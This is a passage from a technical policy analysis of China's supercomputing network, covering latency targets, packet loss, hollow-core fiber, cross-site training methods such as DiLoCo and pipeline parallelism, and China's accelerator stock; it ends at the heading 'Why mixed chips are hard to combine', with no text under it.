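The supercomputing internet "splits" a user's request into parts, which can be quite different kinds of task. Designing an antibody, for example, involves both physical simulation and calculations by an AI model with around ten billion parameters, and each suits a different machine. State television reports that automated computing on the network could cut a month of such work to a week. Passing results between a simulation and a model is far easier than keeping thousands of accelerators synchronized on the same model, though some descriptions of the network make the two sound alike.

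However, CAICT's report lists training across sites and on mixed chips among the modes that Hubei's platform supports, and argues that the largest training jobs need coordination between data centers on the scale of ten thousand accelerators. But it names no model that a customer has trained this way through the platform. Chinese companies have tried cross-site training over special links, but these trials are still some way short of a routine service.

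Placing each whole job at a single site already meets most customers' needs, and demand is shifting further toward jobs that suit this approach. CAICT says training now accounts for more than 70 percent of demand for AI computing, but it expects inference, the work of running finished models to answer users, to reach that share in the future. Each question to a chatbot is a separate small job, so a scheduler can send it to any site that has the model and a free machine.

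Moving a job to another site could also help a training project under attack. A 12-terabyte checkpoint would cross a 100 Gbit/s line in 16 minutes, and the run could continue at the new site if that site already had the training data and enough compatible accelerators. A scheduler can help find the accelerators, but few sites in China have tens of thousands of matching chips, and their owners are probably using them.

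### What the state can see and what it can command

The state can observe far more computing power than its platforms can assign. The 1,450 EFLOPS visible at Pengcheng in August equaled about two-thirds of the national total for June. CAICT reported in April that the national node had gathered just over 100 EFLOPS under common identifiers, about 5 percent of the total at the time. A platform's operator can use an identifier to find out where a machine is and what it can do, but the owner still decides who may use it.

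China Mobile connected its machines in Sichuan to the provincial platform in three stages. It first listed the machines, gave them identifiers and installed a gateway so that the platform could monitor them. It then marked which machines outsiders could use and registered the functions for managing them. Finally, it opened an online shop through which the platform could start a customer's service. The project connected just over 540 PFLOPS, equivalent to about 550 H100s, and served just over ten customers. For machines in the public cloud, the platform can now open and cancel a customer's access.

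Shenzhen's platform is larger. It draws on more than 130 pools of machines around the country that together have over 17,000 P of AI computing, and the city expected to have more than 40,000 P by the end of 2025. Chongqing counts 30,000 P as schedulable. Adding these figures together could count some machines more than once, since an owner can presumably list the same machines on several platforms.

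Official policy leaves most decisions to owners and customers. The planning commission said in June 2026 that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, China Securities Journal reported. Under its 2025 action plan, MIIT aims to connect the "public" computing power of leading companies by 2026 and most public computing power nationwide by 2028. "Public" seems to mean capacity offered to outside customers. If so, the clusters ByteDance or Alibaba use to train their own models would stay outside the system unless the companies chose to rent them out.

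In a crisis, the government would have stronger tools than a marketplace. The large carriers are state-owned, and the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property. The monitoring platforms would help officials locate the accelerators. Someone would then have to stop the other jobs on a large cluster, give the developer access and adapt the training software if the chips were a different make. None of CAICT's case studies describes such an exercise. The state's ability to obtain replacement hardware for a frontier training run therefore depends more on its power over the owners than on the scheduling network.

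### Cables, corridors and the 20-millisecond target

Officials judge the links between hubs mainly by delay, with limits of 20 milliseconds between hubs, 5 within a region and 1 within a city. Huo Xiaoli, a chief expert at China Telecom, told 崔 (2026), in *热点回应丨千公里空芯光纤单程信号传输仅需3.43毫秒*, that the 20-millisecond limit applies in one direction, so a message and its reply may take 40.

According to China Securities Journal, all connections between the eight hubs, and from every province to the hubs, now meet the 20-millisecond limit. State television was a little more cautious in May, saying that China had "initially" met the limit between the hubs.

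The speed of light sets a lower bound on the delay. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, which gives

delay in one direction ≥ 5 microseconds × length of the fiber in kilometers

Horinger in Inner Mongolia and Shaoguan in Guangdong are among the clusters farthest apart, at roughly 1,800 kilometers in a straight line. Light in optical fiber would take 9 milliseconds to cover that distance. The rest of the 20 milliseconds allows for delays in equipment along the way and for detours, since cables follow roads and railways.

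The Chengdu-Chongqing hub has the shortest average delay to the others, at 12.4 milliseconds, according to Huanqiu. The other hubs' clusters are about 1,000 kilometers away on average, and light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel that far one way through a straight glass fiber. More direct cables could shorten the delay considerably if the 12.4 milliseconds is also one-way, but if it is for a round trip, the network is already close to the physical limit.

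At the end of March 2026 there were 145 trunk cables around the hubs, and Zhong counts more than 70 transmission corridors connecting hubs and other important regions. These counts don't establish how much data the cables can carry, which depends on the number of fibers in each cable, the number of wavelengths (colors of light) in each fiber, and the data rate of each wavelength. Huo says the backbone is moving from 400 Gbit/s per wavelength to 800 Gbit/s and 1.6 Tbit/s (1,600 Gbit/s). A fiber with 80 wavelengths carries 32 Tbit/s at 400 Gbit/s per wavelength, or 64 Tbit/s at 800 Gbit/s.

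Carriers are testing fibers with more capacity. In *First Real-time 448Tb/s 7×70.76-km Field Trial*, Chang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used commercial 800 Gbit/s equipment on an installed cable whose fiber has seven cores instead of one. They sent 448 Tbit/s, or 64 Tbit/s per core, over about 71 kilometers.

Even these rates are small compared with the traffic inside a large chip cluster. At China Unicom's data center in Zhongwei, AI servers need more than 200 times as many optical fibers as traditional ones. In a typical training cluster, each accelerator may have its own 400 Gbit/s connection. A fiber carrying 64 Tbit/s in each direction could serve 160 such accelerators at full speed, so a cluster of 10,000 would fill more than 60 fibers. A trunk cable can hold that many, so cost is a tighter limit than physics. Some methods of training across sites also need much less traffic.

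Xinwen Lianbo reported in June that fiber networks between east and west were struggling to keep up with the growth in computing. Carriers are laying new trunk cables along high-speed railways, including one across the Qinling Mountains between Xi'an and Chongqing. The new cables have 16 times the capacity of the previous generation. Pengcheng is also working with carriers and cable makers on a demonstration project for direct, high-capacity, long-distance links. The planning commission has promised a "moderate" expansion of the direct lines between hubs.

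### Why a lost packet costs so much over distance

Networks divide data into packets, and some packets never arrive. This hardly matters for an email or a video, because software requests the missing packets again. Losses matter more when accelerators exchange data, which they commonly do by remote direct memory access (RDMA). RDMA lets one machine write into another's memory without going through the operating system. Engineers developed it for networks inside data centers, where distances are short and losses are rare.

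On a long link, much more data is on its way at any moment. At 400 Gbit/s and a round trip of 40 milliseconds, the sender transmits

400 × 10⁹ bits per second × 0.04 seconds ÷ 8 = 2 × 10⁹ bytes

or 2 gigabytes before it can receive confirmation that the first packet arrived. With a round trip of 10 microseconds inside a building, the amount is half a megabyte.

Many RDMA network cards deal with a missing packet in a simple way. The receiver discards everything that comes after the gap, and the sender starts again from the lost packet. Between hubs, a single loss can therefore force the sender to repeat 2 gigabytes. If W packets fit into one round trip and each has a chance p of getting lost, the useful share of the line's capacity is roughly

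1 ÷ (1 + pW)

For packets of 4 kilobytes, W is about 125 inside the building and 500,000 between the hubs. The formula then gives these shares:

| Packets lost | Useful share inside a building | Useful share between hubs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 95% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 17% |

A loss rate that technicians would barely notice in a data center can thus waste five-sixths of a long line's capacity. Newer network cards can save most of that capacity by resending just the missing packet. But the replacement still takes about 40 milliseconds to arrive, including the time to report the loss, and in standard training all the accelerators may have to wait for it.

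Most data loss happens when too much data reaches a switch at once and its memory overflows. Inside a data center, the switch can send a pause signal that stops the sender within microseconds, but between hubs the signal takes 20 milliseconds to arrive. During that time the sender transmits another gigabyte, on top of the gigabyte already in the fiber, so the switch needs 2 gigabytes of free memory for this one connection. An ordinary data center switch has perhaps one or two hundred megabytes, shared among all its connections.

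Engineers can work around this problem and keep the link lossless by installing much larger memories at both ends or by slowing the sender before a queue builds up. They can also reserve a fixed channel through the optical equipment so that other traffic cannot crowd out the transfer.

Huawei showed a lossless optical system for data centers at a Shanghai trade fair in June 2026. The company claims that the system keeps more than 98 percent of computing efficiency over distance, and presents it as a way to reach the national latency goal of 5 to 20 milliseconds. However, preventing data loss does not shorten the time signals take to travel. China Securities Journal's report does not give the model, distance or number of chips, all of which strongly affect the efficiency figure. CAICT says China Unicom's CubeAI platform has solved the problem of packet loss stopping training runs, but does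 not give loss rates.

### The hollow-core fiber trial

Hollow-core fiber shortens the travel time because the light moves mainly through gas instead of glass. In November 2026, China Telecom announced a trial over 1,007.48 kilometers of this fiber with the fiber maker YOFC and the equipment maker ZTE. The link carried 64 Tbit/s in each direction, and a signal crossed it in 3.43 milliseconds, according to Xinhua's *China completes 1,000-km hollow-core fiber transmission verification* (2026). The signal therefore traveled at about 98 percent of the speed of light in a vacuum. It would take about 5 milliseconds to cross the same length of glass fiber.

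Signals traveled in both directions over a single fiber, with each wavelength carrying 800 Gbit/s, according to the announcement carried in Eastmoney's *中国电信牵头完成全球首个千公里空芯光纤双向实时传输验证* (2026). The team used existing transmission equipment. Huo, whose company led the trial, told 崔 that the setup largely reproduced the conditions of a real cable and left a margin for maintenance.

The air inside earlier hollow-core fibers contained gases such as carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide, which absorb part of the light. The team replaced the air with pure argon and improved the fiber's structure, which brought the loss below 0.1 decibels per kilometer. At 0.1 decibels per kilometer, a tenth of the light remains after 100 kilometers, compared with a hundredth at 0.2. Lower losses allow longer stretches between amplifiers. The manufacturers also had to learn to draw the fiber in much longer pieces, as 崔's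 follow-up, *一周科技热词丨创下新纪录！他们给光修了一条“气体高速公路”* (2026), explains.

Chinese reports call the result a distance record for real-time transmission over hollow-core fiber, but whether it is one depends on how the record is defined. A Microsoft paper, *Real Time Fully Loaded C band Low Latency Long Haul Transmission* (2025), had already reported 25.6 Tbit/s over 1,439 kilometers and 10.3 Tbit/s over more than 6,000. The Chinese trial had a higher capacity and transmitted in both directions at once, which is probably what was new.

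Hollow-core fiber has entered commercial use on shorter routes, such as a line between Shenzhen and Hong Kong that serves securities traders. Earlier in 2026, YOFC and China Telecom sent 51.3 Tbit/s over 206.5 kilometers of a commercial cross-border cable without regenerating the signal, according to TechSpot.

Huo says that hollow-core fiber still costs several hundred times as much as ordinary fiber. She expects it to spread from securities trading to links between large data centers, where Microsoft already uses it, and eventually to support the training of large models between east and west. On a 2,000-kilometer route, it would cut the round trip from 20 milliseconds to just under 14. That would be useful, but the round trip would still take more than a thousand times as long as one inside a data center.

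## Ways to split one training run between hubs

How engineers divide the work determines whether a round trip of 20 or 40 milliseconds rules out training across hubs. They can give every hub a full copy of the model and combine the gradients at each step. They can give each hub different layers of the model. Or they can let each hub train its own copy for many steps before exchanging updates.

This comparison of the methods assumes that two hubs train a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, over a 400 Gbit/s link. Each step processes a batch of 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes 10 seconds of computing. Training needs about six operations per parameter per token, so if the accelerators work at 40 percent of their rated speed, the two hubs together would need about 24 EFLOPS of rated capacity.

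### A copy at every site, combined at every step

In synchronous data parallelism, the standard method, each of the two hubs holds the whole model and works on half of the batch. The accelerators in each hub add up their gradients over the internal network. Only the sum has to cross the link between the hubs, so traffic on it doesn't grow with the number of accelerators. The hubs then average their two sums, apply the same update and start the next step.

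Sending the 2-terabyte gradient takes

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ (400 × 10⁹ bits per second) = 40 seconds

If the accelerators wait for the exchange, a step takes 50 seconds instead of 10, and they are idle 80 percent of the time. The exchange takes longer with more hubs. In a common arrangement, n sites pass partial sums around a ring, and each must send 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradient. This factor is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, so the exchange would take 70 seconds with eight hubs, compared with 40 for two. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, uses the same factor to estimate how much bandwidth different methods need.

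Software can overlap part of the exchange with the computing. The backward pass produces the gradients of the model's last layers first, and these can cross the link while the accelerators still work on the earlier layers. But 10 seconds of computing can overlap with less than 10 seconds of transfer, so most of the 40 seconds would remain.

A faster link would solve the problem more directly. At 64 Tbit/s, the capacity of the hollow-core trial, the gradient would cross between hubs in a quarter of a second. This one customer would need the equivalent of a whole modern fiber, which a state-owned carrier could provide if the project were important enough.

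Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) point out in *ScaleAcross* that this kind of exchange is also very sensitive to jitter, or variation in delay, because one late message holds up every site.

### How much distance matters

The time that a message of M bits takes to cover a distance D is

T = M ÷ B + D ÷ v

where B is the capacity of the link and v is the speed of light in the fiber. For the whole gradient over 1,000 kilometers, the first term is 40 seconds and the second is 5 milliseconds, so distance seems not to matter.

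But training software usually sends gradients in smaller portions of 1 to 100 megabytes. A 100-megabyte portion takes 2 milliseconds to transmit, and a reply from 1,000 kilometers away takes 10 milliseconds. If the software waited for each reply before sending the next portion, the 20,000 portions would take four minutes instead of 40 seconds.

Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of delay in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*. They modeled two data centers 0.3 to 1,000 kilometers apart, with up to 8,192 Nvidia accelerators in total. The accelerators trained 13-billion- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, an older language model, and exchanged gradients layer by layer over an 800 Gbit/s link.

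At distances below 10 kilometers, nearly all of the gradient exchange took place while the chips were computing. At 1,000 kilometers, H100s took about 26 times as long to train the larger model as they did at 0.3 kilometers. With hollow-core fiber, the factor fell to about 17. It was only about 4 on the older A100, because a slower chip leaves more time for the gradients to travel. Doubling the link's capacity in a simulation with 256 accelerators improved the share of time spent computing by less than one percent, so delay was the main obstacle. The team, which works for the fiber maker Corning, concludes that two sites should be 10 to 100 kilometers apart, where hollow-core fiber helps most.

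Nvidia trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs divided between two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. Training ran at more than 96 percent of the speed of the same number of GPUs in one data center.

The software probably explains much of the difference. Nvidia's engineers overlapped the traffic between the sites with the traffic inside them, whereas the simulation has a separate synchronous exchange for each layer. The simulated steps also seem to be very short. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so 96 consecutive 10-millisecond exchanges would add about a second to each step. That would make a 40-millisecond step take 25 times as long, but a 10-second step only about a tenth longer.

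The simulation therefore reflects one way of writing the software more than the limits of fiber. But Nvidia's run was small compared with a frontier run of a hundred thousand accelerators. Unless developers enlarge the batch, adding accelerators shortens each step, which leaves less time to complete the exchange while the accelerators compute.

### Different layers at different sites

A large model is a stack of layers, often a hundred or more, and each works on the output of the one below. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds some of these layers. Suppose the first hub holds the lower half of the stack and the second hub the upper half. Software cuts the batch into small portions called microbatches, and each microbatch goes through the following stages:

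1. The first hub runs the microbatch through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second hub.
2. The second hub runs them through its own layers, compares the model's predictions with the real text and measures the error.
3. The second hub works backward through its layers and sends the first hub a list of how the error depends on each activation.
4. The first hub uses this list to work backward through its own layers.

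After the last microbatch, each hub updates the layers it holds. Parameter gradients never cross the link, because no other hub has those parameters.

The traffic depends on the number of tokens and the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token between layers. Meta's Llama 3 405B, for example, has a width of 16,384. With that width, the activations for one step of the example come to

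16 × 10⁶ tokens × 16,384 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.52 terabytes

and about as much data returns in the other direction. Links carry traffic both ways at once, so this takes 10.5 seconds at 400 Gbit/s, about as long as the computing itself. Many recent models are narrower for their size, because they contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but a width of only 7,168. A trillion-parameter model of that width would need less than 5 seconds per step. The data can also cross in small pieces throughout the step, while the accelerators work on other microbatches.

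*CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) concludes that pipeline parallelism is generally the better choice between data centers. In its simulation of Llama 3 405B on two sites with a 32 Gbit/s link, the pipeline was up to three times as fast as data parallelism. The advantage shrank as the link got faster and became negligible above about 8 Tbit/s. With a 512 Gbit/s link, the pipeline took 1.3 times as long as an ideal single data center.

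Raising the network delay from 4 to 128 milliseconds made little difference in the simulation. Each portion of the model took about 109 milliseconds to process a microbatch, so the accelerators had other work while data was on its way. The official limit of 20 milliseconds between Chinese hubs is well within the range tested.

The main weakness of a pipeline is idle time. The second hub has nothing to do until the first microbatch arrives, and each accelerator group also has gaps at the end of the step. If a simple pipeline has p stages and m microbatches, the idle share is roughly

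(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 8 stages and 16 microbatches, each stage is idle 30 percent of the time, even with no delay between cities. Distance adds more idle time. In the usual schedule, each stage alternates between forward work on one microbatch and backward work on another. If the results it needs for its next task are still in transit, the stage waits, and this can happen with every microbatch.

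CrossPipe is software that schedules work around the measured delay and bandwidth between sites. It also splits the backward pass into two parts. The accelerators first compute the results required at the other site. When they would otherwise be idle, they compute the gradients for their own parameters, which aren't needed elsewhere yet.

Chen and colleagues tested CrossPipe on a model with layers the size of those in Llama 3 70B. They used a single supercomputer and added artificial delays equivalent to 19 to 76 milliseconds of latency and 105 to 421 Gbit/s of bandwidth in a practical setup. CrossPipe cut training time by up to 33.6 percent compared with existing schedules that used the same amount of memory. At the longest delays, a larger batch and twice the memory for activations cut the time per microbatch further, from 0.196 to 0.145 seconds, though the best time without any delay was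 0.108 seconds.

Engineers must also balance a pipeline by giving fewer layers to hubs with slower chips, or the faster hubs will wait for them at every microbatch. Each hub depends completely on the others, since it holds only some of the model's layers.

Inside a data center, developers can also divide a model in other ways, such as spreading a single layer over several accelerators or placing the experts on different machines. These methods need large data exchanges within every layer, so Chen and colleagues rule them out for links between sites.

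### Many steps between exchanges

Low-communication training reduces the number of exchanges. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in 2023. As in data parallelism, every site has a full copy of the model, but the sites synchronize only once every H steps.

Each site m starts from the shared parameters θ and makes H ordinary training steps on its own data. This is the inner update:

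θₘ ← InnerOpt(θₘ, gₘ)

Here gₘ is the gradient from the site's latest batch, and InnerOpt is a standard training algorithm, usually AdamW, which adapts the size of the step for each parameter. After H steps, the sites calculate how far each copy has moved from the shared starting point and take the average over all M sites:

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] ÷ M

DiLoCo treats this average movement as if it were a gradient and uses it for the outer update:

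v ← βv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + βv)

Here v is momentum, a fading record of earlier exchanges. β sets how slowly that record fades, and η sets the size of the outer step. All sites then continue from the new θ. With β = 0 and η = 1, the outer update would just average the copies, but the developers found that momentum gave much better models.

The movement Δ has one number per parameter, so each exchange in the example is still 2 terabytes and takes 40 seconds. If H is 500, however, the sites compute for 5,000 seconds between exchanges, or about 83 minutes. Waiting then takes up only 0.8 percent of the time. This table shows the effect of other links and of compression to 4 bits per number, assuming that computing stops during each exchange:

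| Link and number format | Time per exchange | Time lost, exchange at every step | Time lost, exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s, 16 bits | 160 seconds | 94% | 3.1% |
| 400 Gbit/s, 16 bits | 40 seconds | 80% | 0.8% |
| 400 Gbit/s, 4 bits | 10 seconds | 50% | 0.2% |
| 64 Tbit/s, 16 bits | 0.25 seconds | 2.4% | 0.005% |

With low-communication training, even an ordinary leased line of 100 Gbit/s would be fast enough. The delay of a few milliseconds per message is insignificant next to 83 minutes of computing.

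The saving makes training less effective, because each copy sees different data and drifts from the others between exchanges, so parts of their progress cancel out in the average. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the copies moved in directions nearly at right angles to each other. If M such movements all have length R, their average has a length of about R/√M, or roughly a third of R for eight sites. The team therefore averaged lengths and directions separately for most of the model, which helped most with 16 sites. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explores borrowing techniques for combining separately trained models. Google's team tried several such techniques and found none that beat its two forms of averaging.

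Compression also has a limit. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, reducing the exchanged numbers from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by only 0.09 percent, but reducing them to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent and made the model useless.

### Spreading out the traffic and waiting less

The original DiLoCo sends its data in bursts, so the link is idle for an hour and then overloaded. Streaming DiLoCo, which the same developers presented in 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. The accelerators keep training while a fragment is being sent, and the updated version arrives a few steps later.

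Decoupled DiLoCo, the April 2026 version, split the model into 24 fragments in its main experiments and sent one at every step, so each parameter was synchronized every 24 steps rather than every 500. In the trillion-parameter example, a fragment would be 83 gigabytes and take 1.7 seconds to send at 400 Gbit/s, so the transfer could run entirely in the background of a 10-second step. The link would carry 67 Gbit/s on average, or 17 Gbit/s with 4-bit compression.

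Streaming DiLoCo still made all sites wait for the slowest. In the newer version, a central program called the syncer collects fragments from the sites that are ready, combines them with more weight for sites that have processed more data, and sends the result back. It does not wait for a site that has stopped, so the run can continue if it loses a hub.

The syncer still has to wait a little. The team tested this with two generations of Google's TPU accelerators, which made the slowest sites 18 percent slower than the fastest, and added artificial variation in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight sites, the accelerators did useful work 84 percent of the time. When it went ahead as soon as one site reported, they were always busy, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short extra wait that fitted into the background time brought the score back to 37.0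 and kept the accelerators busy.

Exchanging old information has a similar risk. In their survey of distributed training, *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), Luo, Cai and colleagues note that large models lose accuracy quickly when gradients arrive more than a few steps late. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) instead lets the copies of the model differ slightly after an exchange. Each site mixes its parameters with those of other sites until they roughly agree, so a delayed message does less harm. In tests with models of up to about a billion parameters, this kept the accelerators much busier than DiLoCo did, with comparable or slightly worse training progress.

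### The largest low-communication runs

There is good evidence that splitting a run preserves quality in models of modest size. Decoupled DiLoCo matched data parallelism in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Its most extensive comparison used a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. The average score on text tasks was 69.8 with eight separate groups of accelerators and 70.1 with the standard method. After further training for specific uses, neither model was consistently better. The one trained on separate groups scored lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but higher in mathematics (35.4 against 23.8).

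Most of those experiments tested the algorithm rather than a long-distance connection. For a test over real distances, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of accelerators in four regions of the United States. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, Douillard (2026) reports that the regions exchanged data at 2 to 5 Gbit/s and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. Training was about as fast as with Decoupled DiLoCo in a single data center.

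The factor of 20 makes the standard method look worse than it would be in practice. The team had reserved no extra bandwidth for it, and the paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived". A laboratory that planned to train across regions would rent more capacity first. The equal speed in one place and in four is the more useful finding, because it shows that the training could exchange data over an ordinary connection without slowing down.

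The distance between hubs would add little to the time an exchange takes. Suppose two sites 14,500 kilometers apart trained a model of 32 billion parameters over a 25 Gbit/s link. At two bytes per parameter, one full exchange would take about 20 seconds, while light would take about 145 milliseconds to make the round trip through optical fiber. China's farthest hubs are about an eighth as far apart, so distance alone would not prevent low-communication training between them.

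Other developers have tested much larger models. In March 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in his AI research newsletter on a distributed run with 72 billion parameters (Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*). An earlier issue, Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, describes DiLoCoX, a method tested on a model with 107 billion parameters. Its developers limited the connections between machines to 1 Gbit/s to simulate a poor network and reported a 357-fold speedup over an ordinary exchange of gradients. But they only partially trained the model, and did so on a simulated slow network, so the test provides little evidence about the quality of a finished model.

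These sizes are within a factor of ten or so of a trillion parameters, but the gap in computation is much wider. The 5-billion-parameter comparison took about

6 × 5 × 10⁹ parameters × 10¹² tokens = 3 × 10²² operations

The illustrative frontier run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 33,000 times as much computation. Small losses in quality could grow at that scale, although the trend so far is the opposite. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly lower than one trained with the standard method when both used 26 billion tokens, but slightly higher when both used 1.3 trillion.

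Earlier public efforts also show that a run can work technically and still produce a mediocre model. By 2025 the startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models with around 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents. In Prime Intellect's first run, the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the models did worse on standard tests than others of similar size. The startups mainly wanted to show that such training was possible, so the training method may not have caused the lower scores.

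### What American laboratories have done

Some frontier models have already been trained across more than one data center. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. The distances between the data centers are not public, so they could be in neighboring buildings or on opposite sides of a continent.

Google's sites in the Midwest suggest how far apart the sites in a split run might be. The research firm SemiAnalysis described three sites around Omaha, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa, about 15 miles (25 kilometers) apart, and a fourth about 50 miles (80 kilometers) away in Lincoln. It forecast that they would form a training cluster of about a gigawatt by 2026. Over these distances, a signal takes less than half a millisecond to arrive, and a company can lay or rent enough fiber to exchange gradients at every step. The distances are also within the range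 that Papavasileiou and colleagues recommend.

Larger clusters have increased the need for such connections. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that clusters with 100,000 or more accelerators are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that can join sites in different regions. American companies split training mainly because one place cannot supply enough power. Chinese developers would have a further reason if no single site had enough good chips, and some have already run trials across cities.

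A run split among sites within Inner Mongolia would resemble the Google case more closely than one split between Inner Mongolia and Guizhou. Nvidia's test shows that a few thousand accelerators can exchange gradients at every step over 1,000 kilometers. At frontier scale, developers would have to either pay for very large links between the hubs or rely on low-communication methods. Kryś and colleagues consider it unclear whether those methods can keep up with training in large data centers.

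### Reinforcement learning may be easier to divide

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a programming task, and software scores the results. A training program called the learner then changes the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

Most sites in such a system only need to generate attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering users. They need the model's parameters but don't calculate gradients, so they don't have to synchronize with each other. A trillion parameters at two bytes each fill the memory of 25 H100s, and a group of 32 leaves some memory free for running the model. A data center with 1,200 H100s, about the average capacity of the facilities on China's monitoring platform, could run about 37 copies. Small centers that would be useless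 for ordinary frontier training could therefore contribute if their chips can run the model.

The traffic is also easier to handle. Suppose the sites generate 10,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each before every update. At 8 bytes per token, enough to record the token and the probability the model gave it, the learner receives

10,000 × 20,000 × 8 bytes = 1.6 gigabytes

which takes 0.03 seconds at 400 Gbit/s. The new parameters have to travel in the other direction and take 40 seconds, or 10 seconds if the sites can use a 4-bit version. Attempts at hard problems can last many minutes, and a site can continue with the old parameters until the new ones have arrived.

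The attempts then come from a slightly outdated model. The learner can correct for this by comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions give to the same attempt. If the versions differ too much, the correction becomes unreliable and the learner has to discard the attempts. Using different makes of chip can cause a smaller version of the same problem, because they round numbers differently, which slightly changes the probabilities.

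Kryś and colleagues also consider this later stage of training particularly suitable for scattered computers, but the early evidence is mixed. Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning on distributed machines to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that seemed to do worse than the model it started from. Kryś and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the distributed method or a more general problem with reinforcement learning.

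The learner is harder to split between hubs. It must compute gradients for all trillion parameters, so it needs either a cluster of closely connected accelerators or one of the methods for dividing ordinary training. That cluster can be much smaller than the whole system if most of the computation goes into generating attempts, but the other sites cannot improve the model without it.

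## Which chips China has, and its trials of cross-site training

A training run is easier to split across hubs when they all have the same kind of accelerator. China's stock is unusually mixed because successive US export rules changed which chips its companies could buy, and Chinese manufacturers have met only part of the remaining demand.

### The chips in the data centers

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up sales, smuggling and rentals, and converts every chip into H100-equivalents by its rated speed on 8-bit numbers. The total comes to 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague's separate estimate, which starts from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, gave nearly the same result. About a million of the H100-equivalents are in foreign data centers. The rest are in China:

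| Chip | Estimated number | One chip compared with an H100 | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 0.32 | 101,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 1.0 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, mostly H100, H200 and B200 | — | 1 to 2.5 | 452,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 499,000 |
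| Nine other Chinese makes | 1,195,000 | 0.13 to 0.26 | 204,000 |

Adding a small number of AMD chips brings the total to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The official totals for the end of 2025 and March 2026 correspond to 1.6 and 1.9 million, so the two ways of counting agree surprisingly well. Some of the agreement may be luck, because the number of smuggled chips is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

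The H20 is by far the most common chip in the table, but it was a poor choice for training. Nvidia designed it to stay under the American limits on arithmetic speed and gave it fast memory instead, which suits inference. The smuggled chips are much faster, but Nvidia won't service them, and according to ChinaTalk it is unclear how many work in large clusters.

Chinese makers are gaining a larger share of new sales. IDC counted about 2 million accelerators shipped to Chinese data centers in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei 572,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head had 7 percent of the market, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent.

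IDC did not specify which Nvidia models it counted, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), and the mix could greatly change the chips' total processing power. The US Commerce Department eased its license policy in January 2026 and now reviews exports of chips like the H200 to China case by case, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The 678,000 chips would match the processing power of about 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, and nearly seven times as many if they were all H200s.

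Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal on paper to 880,000 H100s. Half of them are the 950PR, which Huawei designed for processing users' prompts. It has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C because Huawei cannot get enough of the fast memory that leading AI chips use. The chips better suited to training are an estimated 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT, a version with faster memory that was due in the last quarter of the year. Together they equal about half a million H100s.

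DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an Nvidia H100 in practice, compared with 77 percent on paper. Epoch AI attributes such gaps partly to Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's.

There is less information about which chips are in which hub. Huxiu reports Ascend clusters in Qingyang, Gui'an, Horinger and Ulanqab, so at least three of the western hubs could contribute Huawei chips to a shared training run.

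### Why mixed chips are hard to combine

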